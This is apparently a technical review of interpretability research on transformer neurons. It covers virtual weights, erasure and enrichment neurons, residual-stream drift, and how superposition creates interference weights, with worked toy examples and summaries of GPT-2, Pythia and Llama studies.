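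The strongest alignments are within a single layer, so they can't be connections. A layer reads the residual stream before writing to it, so nothing a neuron writes can reach another neuron in the same layer at that position. Kearney found that many of the matching vectors were the read and write vectors of a single neuron. A shared direction wouldn't explain why a neuron's read vector matches its own write vector in particular.

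Kearney called such a neuron a "preserve" neuron if it writes in the direction it reads, and an "erase" or "erasure" neuron if it writes in the opposite direction. The proposed explanation treats the residual stream as limited memory. Erasure neurons would clear information that later layers no longer need, as Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021. Preserve neurons would strengthen a feature so that other neurons' outputs don't obscure it.

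To test this, Kearney picked a few neurons of each kind from layer 1 of GPT-2, where they seemed most common, and ran the model on the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text. Adding an erasure neuron's output narrowed the distribution of the stream's values along the neuron's read direction and moved it closer to zero. The new values no longer tracked the original ones well. Preserve neurons widened the distribution, which often had two peaks, as it might for a yes-or-no feature.

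Kearney also removed single neurons' contributions from the layer's output. The layer's total output along that direction correlated strongly with its input when a preserve neuron was included, but the correlation vanished or reversed when it was removed. So one neuron among thousands can dominate what a layer does to one direction. This is decent evidence for the mechanism in the neurons Kearney picked, but it doesn't show that later neurons or the model's predictions depend on it.

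### How common are erasure and enrichment?

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues measured the same quantity, the cosine between a neuron's read and write vectors, in versions of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium and in Pythia 160M. Almost all neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had nearly opposite read and write vectors. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues listed this among results they couldn't explain, but it fits Kearney's account. A neuron that is nearly always active can shrink both high and low values of the stream along its read direction, while a rarely active one can subtract only when that value is high.

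They also found that these cosines rarely go beyond about 0.8 in either direction. When a neuron's write vector has a cosine of −0.8 with its read vector, the part of the write vector perpendicular to the read vector is still 0.6 times the write vector's full length. So even the most extreme erasure neurons also write along a direction they don't read from.

The broadest evidence comes from the twelve gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied. They call neurons that write along a direction they read "enrichment" neurons, and those that write against it "depletion" neurons, using a cutoff of 0.5 for the absolute cosine. Each neuron has only one write vector and two read vectors, so the result isn't inflated by a search over many pairs, and 0.5 is far beyond chance.

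In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along or against at least one of their read directions by this standard. In layers 7 to 11, as many as half do. More than 80% of these neurons belong to a class called conditional enrichment, in which the write vector resembles $w^{\text{in}}$ and the gate vector is roughly perpendicular to both. Such a neuron amplifies the component of its input along $w^{\text{in}}$, whether positive or negative, provided the gate is open.

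All twelve models follow the same broad pattern, with a median cosine between $w^{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}$ that is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. GPT-2's depletion neurons are instead mostly in early layers, so Kearney's results for layer 1 probably don't carry over to the same depth in a modern model.

Gerstner and Schütze suspect that enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the residual stream contains "Ireland". They also suspect that late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction. They did not test either idea by removing neurons. Their case studies cover six hand-picked neurons from late layers of OLMo-7B, including one that promotes *review* when the stream already points towards that word.

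Enrichment can produce a large virtual weight between neurons in different layers without much new computation. If an early neuron amplifies the direction it reads, and a later neuron reads the same direction, the two have a strong connection. But the later neuron might have responded anyway to the signal that was already there.

### Connections to later components

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for outliers in how neurons' write vectors line up with later parts of the model, mostly the output matrix and the attention heads rather than other neurons. From about halfway through GPT-2 Medium, they found more and more neurons whose write vectors raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Near the end, neurons that lower the scores of such a set become more common than those that raise them. The pattern held across five GPT-2 Medium models trained from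 different random starting points and was largely the same in five Pythia models.

Their attention example is closer to a neuron-to-neuron connection. Heads often put most of their attention on the first token. A head's output for that token is very small, so attending to it has little effect on the stream. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, this output is about 19 times smaller than the output for other tokens. Since the first token is always the same marker, the direction that raises a head's attention to it is fixed and can be treated as a read vector. Gurnee and colleagues took the dot product of this vector with every earlier neuron's write vector and compared the scores with those of random directions.

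They then tested some of the extreme cases. For one layer 5 head, the highest-scoring layer 4 neuron was neuron 3594. Deleting the neuron's contribution from only that head's input made the head attend less to the first token and produce a larger output. In this case, the weights identified a real connection with an understandable function, switching the head off.

### Neuron pairs across layers

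Direct studies of neuron pairs are much rarer. Wang scored every possible pair of a writing and a reading component in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, including all the neuron pairs. For two neurons, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between their weight vectors. The full calculation took 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 11 minutes for Pythia 6.9B on one consumer graphics card, so computing time clearly isn't why such studies are rare. But the paper's main findings are about attention heads. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs have alignment scores far from chance, and many of those pairs are less aligned than random directions would be. To Wang's knowledge, nobody had mapped a whole transformer before, and the closest earlier attempt left out MLPs.

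Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons per model accounted for more than half of the gap between the right and wrong answers. They varied the activation of these core neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. Most of the units were MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons.

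The units whose read vectors aligned best with a core neuron's write vector, relative to random neurons in the same layer, tended to respond most. The rank correlation between alignment and response ranged from 0.55 in Llama 3 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 2 9B. This is encouraging for reading connections from weights, though it only concerns their ranking. The alignment score ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether a unit supports or opposes the core neuron. The score also predicted how much a unit mattered in the undisturbed model about as well as it predicted the response. All the units had write vectors linked to words about truth or falsity, so they aren't a random sample of neurons.

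Their control has the same limitation as Kearney's result. One neuron in Qwen2.5 7B scored 14 standard deviations above the random neurons in its layer, but it is in the same layer as one core neuron and an earlier layer than the other, so neither core neuron's output could reach it. Two neurons that deal with the same subject can evidently have closely aligned weights without either feeding the other.

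### Does the stream's coding drift between layers?

A common objection to all these comparisons is that the residual stream may store the same information along different directions at different depths. The dot product of a layer 3 write vector with a layer 20 read vector would then compare vectors from two different encodings.

The main evidence comes from the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output matrix to the stream partway through. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this fails badly in some models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Even where the lens is useful, it systematically favours certain tokens. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer. Some researchers have proposed doing the same for virtual weights.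 With a matrix $T$ that translates the earlier layer's stream into the later layer's, the corrected weight would be

$$w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot T\, w^{\text{out}}_i$$

Drift affects how much of neuron $i$'s total influence on a later neuron is direct. It doesn't affect the direct connection itself, because neuron $i$'s own contribution stays in the stream unchanged, apart from the rescaling. Suppose a neuron writes $(1,0)$ and a later one reads $(0,1)$, so their virtual weight is zero. If a layer in between moves the signal from the first coordinate to the second, the earlier neuron still influences the later one. A translation $T$ that learned this move would give a corrected weight of 1. Writing $T = I + (T - I)$ separates the direct and indirect parts, since $I$ gives the ordinary virtual weight and $T - I$ estimates the influence through other layers.

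So the correction measures something different. It may also drop information that only the middle layers use, because the tuned lens is trained to predict output tokens. A translation fitted to the residual stream itself would avoid that, but it would learn from correlations. If two features usually occur together, $T$ could map one to the other even when no layer does. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of correction on a table of neuron connections.

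It is also hard to say how much drift there is. After subtracting each layer's average vector, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the stream is relatively similar from one layer to the next, and more so in larger models. But small changes can add up. If the cosine between neighbouring layers were 0.9 and each layer added something perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine across ten layers would be only 0.35. The original signal would still be present along its original direction, though, so a low cosine between streams doesn't prove drift either.

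The weights give somewhat more direct evidence. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared the strongest direction of each weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B with that of the same matrix in the next layer. The average cosine was 0.80 for the gate matrices, 0.61 for the other input matrices and 0.70 for the output matrices. The strongest reading and writing directions therefore drift slowly with depth, though each is only one direction out of 4,096. That layers share dominant directions is another reason not to use random vectors as the baseline.

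### The mass of small weights

Strong alignment between two vectors is good evidence that training aligned them. These alignments are worth investigating when the reading neuron is in a later layer, as with the neuron that switches off an attention head. But they are a tiny part of the table, and the rest is much harder to interpret.

In GPT-2 Small, about 17% of random pairs have a cosine of at least 0.05, which is some 1.6 million pairs between two layers. A true connection with a cosine of 0.05 couldn't be distinguished from these by its cosine alone. A low cosine also doesn't show that two neurons deal with different things. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two read vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to detect the same concept. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third, as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a cosine of about 0.7 to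 $(1,1)$.

We also can't assume that small weights are negligible. Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 Small reads from an earlier layer of 3,072 neurons, and all their cosines to it are at chance level except for one of 0.4. If the vectors all have the same length and 5% of the chance-level neurons are active at equal strength, about 154 of them contribute. Their contributions partly cancel, but the total is typically about $\sqrt{154/768} \approx 0.45$, slightly more than the 0.4 from the strong connection. With ten earlier layers instead of one, the total would be about 1.4.

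## Why superposition makes the connections dense and noisy

Most entries in a table of virtual weights are small, but almost none are exactly zero. Superposition can produce such a table even if the model's computation depends on only a few of the connections. Interference arises because the residual stream has limited width, and it gets worse when neurons mix features.

### A narrow stream between many neurons

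In 2021, Elhage and colleagues imagined a 50-layer transformer with 100 times as many neurons as stream dimensions on each side of its midpoint. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, roughly 410,000 earlier neurons have 168 billion direct connections to roughly 410,000 later ones, all through the same 4,096 numbers. They call the stream a "bottleneck activation" and expected it to be unusually hard to interpret, which was a major reason for turning to virtual weights. But the bottleneck still limits the values that the virtual weights can take.

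The argument for interference depends on the model sending more independent signals than the stream has dimensions. The neuron counts make this plausible but don't prove it. If all 410,000 earlier neurons dealt with the same 4,000 features, each feature could have its own perpendicular direction, and the features wouldn't interfere.

### Why a sparse table doesn't fit

Suppose a model needs $n$ separate one-to-one connections, from earlier unit 1 to later unit 1, from earlier unit 2 to later unit 2, and so on. The ideal table is the identity matrix $I$, with $n$ ones and zeros everywhere else. The actual table $V$ has rank at most $d$, the width of the stream. If $n$ is larger than $d$, there are at least $n-d$ perpendicular patterns of earlier activity that $V$ turns into zero. The ideal table passes each of these patterns on unchanged, so each one adds at least 1 to the squared error:

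$$\sum_{j,i} (V_{ji} - I_{ji})^2 \;\geq\; n - d$$

Shi and colleagues give this bound for reading $n$ features out of $d$ dimensions. With GPT-2 Small's 3,072 neurons per layer and 768 dimensions, the error is at least 2,304. An all-zero table would have an error of 3,072, so the best possible table reduces the error by only a quarter.

This doesn't yet show that the table must be dense. A model could carry 768 of the connections perfectly and drop the other 2,304, which would give the minimum error and a very sparse table. The density comes from keeping them all. If every intended connection has strength 1, the diagonal of $V$ adds up to $n$, and a matrix of rank $d$ with that diagonal must have squared entries totalling at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this, so the unwanted entries account for at least

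$$\frac{n(n-d)}{d}$$

In the GPT-2 example, that is 9,216 spread over 9.4 million entries, which gives a typical entry size of about 0.031. Random directions would give 0.036, so even the best arrangement is only slightly better than chance. As $n$ grows, the advantage shrinks toward zero.

The argument applies only to tables with many independent connections. If all of a layer's important connections started from the same 500 neurons, the ideal table would have rank at most 500 and would fit into 768 dimensions without error.

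### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features, $A$, $B$ and $C$, in a stream with two dimensions. Let them be unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac12$. This triangle is one of the shapes that appeared in the small networks Elhage and colleagues trained for *Toy Models of Superposition*. If one earlier neuron writes each feature and one later neuron reads each feature, the virtual weights are:

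| | from $A$ | from $B$ | from $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| to $A$ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| to $B$ | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| to $C$ | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The six unwanted entries give a squared error of $6 \times \tfrac14 = 1.5$, and the bound is $3 - 2 = 1$. Multiplying every entry by $\tfrac23$ reduces the error to the bound. The diagonal entries become $\tfrac23$ and the others $-\tfrac13$, so all nine differ from their targets by $\tfrac13$, and the squared error is $9 \times \tfrac19 = 1$. But the scaled table is no easier to read, because the unwanted connections are still half as strong as the intended ones.

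### Neurons that mix features

So far each neuron has dealt with a single feature. To include polysemantic neurons, write the vectors of earlier neuron $i$ and later neuron $j$ as sums of feature directions $u_f$, each of length 1:

$$w^{\text{out}}_i = \sum_f \alpha_{if}\, u_f, \qquad w^{\text{in}}_j = \sum_g \beta_{jg}\, u_g$$

The virtual weight is then a double sum over pairs of features, which splits into two parts:

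$$V_{ji} = \sum_f \sum_g \alpha_{if}\,\beta_{jg}\,(u_f \cdot u_g) = \underbrace{\sum_f \alpha_{if}\,\beta_{jf}}_{\text{shared-feature terms}} + \underbrace{\sum_{f \neq g} \alpha_{if}\,\beta_{jg}\,(u_f \cdot u_g)}_{\text{cross terms}}$$

Suppose the earlier neuron writes $A + B$ and the later one reads $A + C$. They share only feature $A$, which contributes $+1$. The cross terms are $A \cdot C$, $B \cdot A$ and $B \cdot C$, each equal to $-\tfrac12$, so the virtual weight is

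$$1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12$$

Anyone reading the table would conclude that the first neuron inhibits the second, although the true connection from $A$ to $A$ is excitatory.

The mistake can't be detected from the weights alone. $A$, $B$ and $C$ add up to zero, so $A + B$ is the same vector as $-C$. A neuron that adds two of the features therefore has the same write vector as one that suppresses the third. Whenever features outnumber dimensions, many sets of coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fit the same weights. Choosing between them requires more information, such as when the neuron is active, or an assumption that most coefficients are zero.

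The more features each neuron mixes, the harder it is to find a feature that two neurons share. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a layer of 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and under some training objectives each neuron was used for 10 to 12 features. Suppose feature directions are random, and two neurons in GPT-2 Small each mix ten features with equal weight and share exactly one. The raw weight between them is the sum of one shared-feature term of 1 and 99 cross terms with a typical size of 0.036 each. The cross terms typically add up to about 0.36, so the connection is still visible in the raw weight. But each vector is about $\sqrt{10}$ long, so the cosine is only 0.1, give or take 0.036. The best chance match between one neuron and a later layer has a cosine of about 0.13, so a search for the strongest alignments could easily miss this connection.

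The amount of mixing probably varies with depth. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the weights of the Pythia models that the first quarter of the MLP layers has substantially more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem dedicated to a single broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, so neurons may be less mixed than researchers have supposed.

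### Two sources of interference

Mixed neurons and a narrow stream can each distort a virtual weight without the other. The three-feature example shows this if we also calculate the weights for a wider stream, with a perpendicular direction for each feature:

| | Three dimensions, features perpendicular | Two dimensions, features 120° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Writes $A$, reads $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| Writes $A$, reads $C$ | 0 | −1/2 |
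| Writes $A + B$, reads $A + C$ | 1 | −1/2 |

The middle row has no mixed neurons, but the narrow stream still creates a connection between unrelated features. In the bottom row, widening the stream restores the correct sign, but the weight is still misleading. When $B$ activates the earlier neuron, that neuron still contributes to a later one that is supposed to detect $A$ or $C$. The virtual weight can't be right for both $A$ and $B$ because it is the same whichever feature activates the neuron.

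The two problems need different remedies. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders address the mixed neurons. At best, they remove the bottom row and leave the other two, including the $-\tfrac12$ between $A$ and $C$. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that in real transformers even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through a low-dimensional stream, which would force the virtual weights between them into superposition. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition.

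A wider stream would remove the $-\tfrac12$ but wouldn't separate the features inside each neuron. It also isn't an option for a model that is already trained. Researchers studying such a model have to decide which connections to disregard, and that requires a definition of an interference weight.

### Why the model still works

A table with so many wrong entries can still produce the right behaviour. In the example with unmixed neurons and a two-dimensional stream, suppose each later neuron has a ReLU and no bias. If only $A$ is active, with strength 1, the three pre-activations are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so the output is the same as with the ideal table.

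Errors appear when features are active together. If $A$ and $B$ are both active at 1, the later neurons that read them each receive only $\tfrac12$. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and the stream is zero, so no later computation can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

This tradeoff is worthwhile when features are sparse. Suppose each feature is present at strength 1 on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then present on about 0.03% of inputs, and the average squared error is about 0.00015. A model that gave $A$ and $B$ perpendicular directions and ignored $C$ would have an average squared error of 0.01, about 66 times as much.

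Whether a network gains from superposition depends on its activation function. In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that a linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, which explains why their networks tended to have negative overlaps between features.

A negative bias can help a ReLU remove positive interference. Five features spaced evenly around a circle each have a positive overlap of about 0.31 with their nearest neighbours. A bias of $-0.31$ cancels these overlaps but also reduces the real signal from 1 to 0.69. Scaling up the weights and the bias by about 1.45 restores the signal to 1 and keeps the interference at zero. The toy networks learned a milder version of this, with a slight negative bias and adjusted vector lengths. Language models mostly use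 smoother activation functions, which leave some of the interference. GELU, the function in GPT-2, turns an input of $-\tfrac12$ into about $-0.15$, where a ReLU would give zero.

Mixed neurons can also give correct results as a group. Suppose three earlier neurons write $A+B$, $A+C$ and $B+C$, and each is active at 1 when either of its features is present. Three later neurons read the same combinations. When only $A$ is present, the first two earlier neurons are active, and the stream holds

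$$(A + B) + (A + C) = A + (A + B + C) = A$$

The later neuron that reads $A+C$ receives $-\tfrac12$ from the first earlier neuron and $+1$ from the second, which total $\tfrac12$, so it correctly activates. The neuron that reads $A+B$ also receives $\tfrac12$, and the one that reads $B+C$ receives $-1$ and stays inactive. The misleading weight of $-\tfrac12$ causes no error because another neuron is always active at the same time and outweighs it.

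### When too many sources are active

Sparsity protects the model only up to a point. Suppose many earlier units are active at strength 1, each writing along a random unit direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream. A later neuron reads a different unit direction and should activate only if one particular signal of strength 1 is present. Each irrelevant source typically adds or subtracts about $1/64$, so $k$ of them add noise of about $\sqrt{k/4096}$. With a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, the results are:

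| Active sources | Typical noise | Chance of a false activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically zero |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

At 1,000 sources, the noise is about half the size of the signal. The neuron wrongly activates on about one in six inputs that lack the signal, and fails to activate on the same fraction of inputs that contain it.

The noise depends on how many sources are active, not on how many features the model could represent, so a model can store an enormous number of rare features. But storing more features creates more opportunities for error. With 100 active sources and 100,000 later units, a false-activation rate of 0.07% means about 70 false activations at a time.

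A thousand active neurons would not be unusual, since that is only 6% of one layer in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 32 layers. Because trained models work well, their active neurons can't behave like a thousand equally strong, independent sources. Some contributions may be small, and others may be coordinated, as in the last example, where two active neurons together represented one feature.

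The calculation also assumes that positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all 1,000 had the same sign, they would add up to $1000/64 \approx 16$, far more than the signal. Ordinary text may rarely produce such a combination, but an attacker could look for one. In the toy models, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen disturbances more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues review a proof that for one fixed linear map to read every combination of $k$ active features accurately, including these worst cases, the width must grow almost with the square of $k$.

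### Overlap that helps

Features in real text don't occur independently. If they did, it would be reasonable to call the shared-feature terms signal and the cross terms noise.

Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength, and the model stores both in one dimension, each with a vector of length $1/\sqrt2$. When the model reads the first feature back, half of the value comes from the feature's own vector and half from the cross term, which is the overlap with the second feature's vector. The two halves add up to the correct value, so removing the cross term would halve the result.

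Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that trained networks use overlap in this way. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these lists. Each word is a known feature, so there is no uncertainty about what the network represents. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". If a chunk mentions all the months, their effects on "Christmas" cancel.

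Related words formed clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when training also penalised large weights. The penalty favours helpful overlap because it allows shorter vectors. The ReLU still suppressed the interference that didn't match the correlations. The network is much simpler than a language model, but researchers have seen similar clusters and a similar circle of months in language models.

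Results from the earlier toy models were more mixed. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to represent correlated features as perpendicular, with positive overlap only when there were too few dimensions to keep them perpendicular. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap negatively. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two groups of 100 features, with only one group active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative, which shows that a large weight can connect two features that are never active together.

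Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. For two features with unit directions, their "effective interference" is

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the dot product of the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features of our triangle, each active at strength 1 on 1% of inputs and independent of each other, have an effective interference of $-0.5 \times 0.0001 = -0.00005$. A pair with an overlap of only $1/64$ that is active together on 1% of inputs reaches 0.00016, about three times as much.

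Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative values destructive, but they warn that the sign doesn't show whether an interaction helps or harms the model. Applying the same idea to virtual weights would raise another difficulty, because a strongly inhibitory connection can prevent two units from ever being active together. A co-activation rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the connection is useless.

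### Computing with overlapping features

In most of these examples, a network carries features from one place to another. An MLP layer also has to compute new features from the old ones, so some connections that look unwanted serve a purpose.

In one of the toy models, a network had to output the absolute value of each input feature, with fewer hidden neurons than features. Features had to share neurons, so one feature could excite the output for an unrelated feature. According to Shi and colleagues, the trained network countered this with a second neuron that inhibited the unrelated output at the same time. The output's ReLU then removed any remaining negative value. In a table of connections, the inhibition would look like a meaningless link between unrelated features, but deleting it would let the unwanted excitation through.

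Some designs spread a calculation so widely that no single connection represents it. In a construction that Shi and colleagues review, each neuron takes input from a random selection of yes-or-no features and activates if at least two of them are present. A later unit detects whether two particular features are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other features also activate some of these neurons, but few features are present at once, so this happens rarely enough for the average to be reliable. Every neuron is polysemantic by design. The formula for the number of neurons contains a factor that is about 25 billion for a million features, so the construction proves that such a design is possible but is not practical.

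Training also doesn't always find a solution of this kind. The 50-neuron layer that had to process 100 features shared its neurons among them only when the training objective penalized large errors especially heavily. With ordinary squared error, it computed half of the features and dropped the rest.

Errors can also build up when one layer's noisy output becomes the next layer's input. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* reports that an earlier scheme for compressing many small networks into one failed for this reason, and presents a corrected version. Shi and colleagues describe another approach, which alternates layers that compute with layers that clean up the features. The connections of a clean-up layer would be essential to the model, even though they add no new features.

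The observed weights may not even be sums of the intended connections. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that must multiply each of two features by 2. If the features are never active together, the network can store them as positive and negative values in a single dimension. One weight of 2 then doubles both, whereas adding the two intended weights would give 4. Compressed sensing techniques, which recover a sparse list of numbers from a smaller set of weighted sums, may therefore fail to recover the intended connections from the observed weights.

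## What makes a connection interference

Whether a virtual weight counts as interference depends on the definition, and Olah and colleagues give two. One compares the weight with its counterpart in a larger, uncompressed model. The other compares the model's loss with and without the weight.

### Two definitions

Imagine a version of the model with a separate dimension for every feature. The weight it would have from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is the ideal weight, $W^*_{ji}$, an idea from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The ideal-weight definition splits each observed virtual weight into two parts:

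$$V_{ji} = W^*_{ji} + \text{interference}_{ji}$$

The loss definition doesn't split weights. It sorts them by what happens when we set one to zero and leave the rest alone:

$$\Delta L(V_{ji}) = L(\text{model with } V_{ji} = 0) - L(\text{model})$$

The whole weight is real if $\Delta L$ is above a small threshold and interference otherwise. Olah and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0001.

In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the definitions agree. The weight from $B$ to $A$ is $-\tfrac12$, but the ideal weight is 0. Removing the weight changes $A$'s output only when $A$ and $B$ are active together, and then it brings the output closer to the correct value. This lowers the loss, so $\Delta L$ is negative.

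*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adopts the loss definition and describes interference weights as "irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior". This wording doesn't quite match the formula, because a weight that helps on some inputs and hurts equally on others has a $\Delta L$ of zero but still affects the model's behaviour.

The choice of definition matters even more for neurons. A neuron that responds to "social security" and many unrelated phrases has no counterpart in an uncompressed model, so there is no ideal weight to compare its connections with. The loss definition works for any two units, but for polysemantic neurons it gives only a single net score to a weight that carries one useful connection and several harmful ones.

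### How the definitions can disagree

In the previous section's example, two features share one dimension, so all four virtual weights are $\tfrac12$. Suppose both features are active at strength 1 on 9% of inputs, and each is active alone on another 1%.

An uncompressed network would have no connection from the second feature to the first feature's output, so the ideal-weight definition counts that entire weight of $\tfrac12$ as interference. But removing it would lower the first output from 1 to $\tfrac12$ on the 9% of inputs with both features. It would also correct an error of $\tfrac12$ on the 1% with only the second feature. With squared error,

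$$\Delta L = 0.09 \times \tfrac14 - 0.01 \times \tfrac14 = 0.02$$

This is 200 times the threshold, so the weight is real by the loss definition. The network in this example performs principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing correlated data. Prieto and colleagues describe that method as a form of superposition in which interference reinforces the signal.

The opposite disagreement occurs with rare features. If a feature is active at strength 1 on one input in 100,000, and its only connection has exactly the ideal weight of 1, removing the connection raises the average squared error by 0.00001. Because this increase is so small, the connection counts as interference under the loss definition, even though its weight is ideal.

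A third problem is that the loss definition tests weights one at a time. Suppose two earlier neurons are always active together and send $+1$ and $-1$ to a later ReLU neuron that should ignore both. Removing the $-1$ lets the $+1$ through and causes an error, so the $-1$ counts as real. Removing the $+1$ causes no error, so the $+1$ counts as interference. Removing both is also harmless. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) criticises the loss definition for ignoring such joint effects.

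Neither definition is practical for a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and the loss definition requires a separate test for each. The ideal-weight definition requires building and training the uncompressed model. Olah and colleagues warn that this training could also change the features or add connections that the original model had no room for.

### The 2023 observations

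The concept came from measurements Bricken and colleagues made in their one-layer language model. They calculated the "logit weight" from each sparse autoencoder feature to every output token. This is a virtual weight from the feature to the token's score, with an approximation for normalisation.

The weights of a feature for Hebrew text fell into two groups. Most tokens were in one large group, and Hebrew characters and fragments of characters formed a smaller group with high weights. A feature for Arabic script had the same pattern, with the large group centred on zero.

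Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model that differed only in its random seed, and found a matching Arabic feature in it. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights matched less closely. Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, while the weights in the large central group were relatively uncorrelated. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this group was "weight interference", and that the model would ideally have had zeros there.

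The distinction was less clear for a feature for base64, an encoding that turns binary data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Tokens specific to base64 had high weights, but the weights decreased gradually from those tokens to unrelated ones. For example, the token "fr" can occur in a base64 string but is also an abbreviation for French. A moderate weight from the base64 feature to "fr" could therefore be correct, even if many interference weights are just as large.

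### A hundred connections through 20 dimensions

Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether superposition could produce these patterns, so they returned to the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The input $x$ lists the strengths of 100 features, $h$ has 20 dimensions, and the network learns to reproduce $x$. Each feature is active on 2% of inputs, so about two are active at a time.

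The 2022 work treated this as a model of how networks store features. Olah and colleagues interpreted it as a circuit with 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. An uncompressed network would implement it with the identity matrix. The compressed network's virtual weights are $V = W^{\top}W$, which has 100 diagonal entries and 9,900 off-diagonal entries that should be zero. If every diagonal entry were 1, the squares of the unwanted entries would total at least $n(n-d)/d = 400$, so a typical unwanted entry would have a size of about 0.2.

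That leaves plenty of room between interference and real weights. The histogram of the trained network's weights resembled the one for the Hebrew feature. Olah and colleagues had stopped training early because doing so gave a better match to the language model.

They then trained a second network with a different seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sampled data. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. This makes sense because a feature's weight to itself is the squared length of its vector, which is positive whichever way the vector points. Its weight to another feature depends on the angle between their vectors, and nothing in this model's data favours one arrangement of the vectors over another. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between the two networks. The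 interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree.

Interference can have a regular structure and large weights, so it doesn't always look like noise. In fully trained networks with a feature density of 0.25, the features formed pentagons, in which some overlaps are about $-0.81$. These negative weights are almost as large in magnitude as a real weight of 1.

### A circuit in which the two groups overlap

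In the identity circuit, all the real weights are about equally large, unlike those of the base64 feature. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model, which has to approximate

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

where every entry of $v$ is $-0.1$. The matrix $A$ divides 128 features into 8 blocks of 16, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, about 10% of the possible connections exist, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This gives about 205 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The network has only 16 dimensions to carry them:

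$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b)$$

The virtual weights are now $V = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. Each feature is active on 30% of inputs, so about 38 are active at a time.

In this network the real and interference weights overlap heavily. A rough calculation shows why a size threshold can't separate them. Suppose the real weights keep their ideal values, and the interference weights are normally distributed around zero with a typical size of 0.2. Then the weights above each threshold would be:

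| Keep weights above | Real weights kept | Interference weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 100 of 205 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 185 of 205 | about 5,000 |

If the identity circuit had the same interference, a threshold of 0.8 would keep all 100 real weights and probably nothing else. Thresholding is harder in the block circuit because many real weights are small and there are about 80 times as many places for interference as real weights.

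Olah and colleagues chose this setup because it reproduced what they had seen in the language model. To find it, they had to avoid pairs of networks that learned the same arrangement from both seeds and pairs that learned very different solutions. They couldn't find a version that kept all the desired properties when trained to convergence. When Arora and colleagues replicated the model, they got consistent results only after fixing $W_{\text{down}}$ in advance and training just $W_{\text{up}}$. The toy models therefore show that superposition can produce the 2023 patterns, but they don't show that it caused them. More direct evidence came in 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson found large weights in a trained one-layer transformer that only worsen its predictions.

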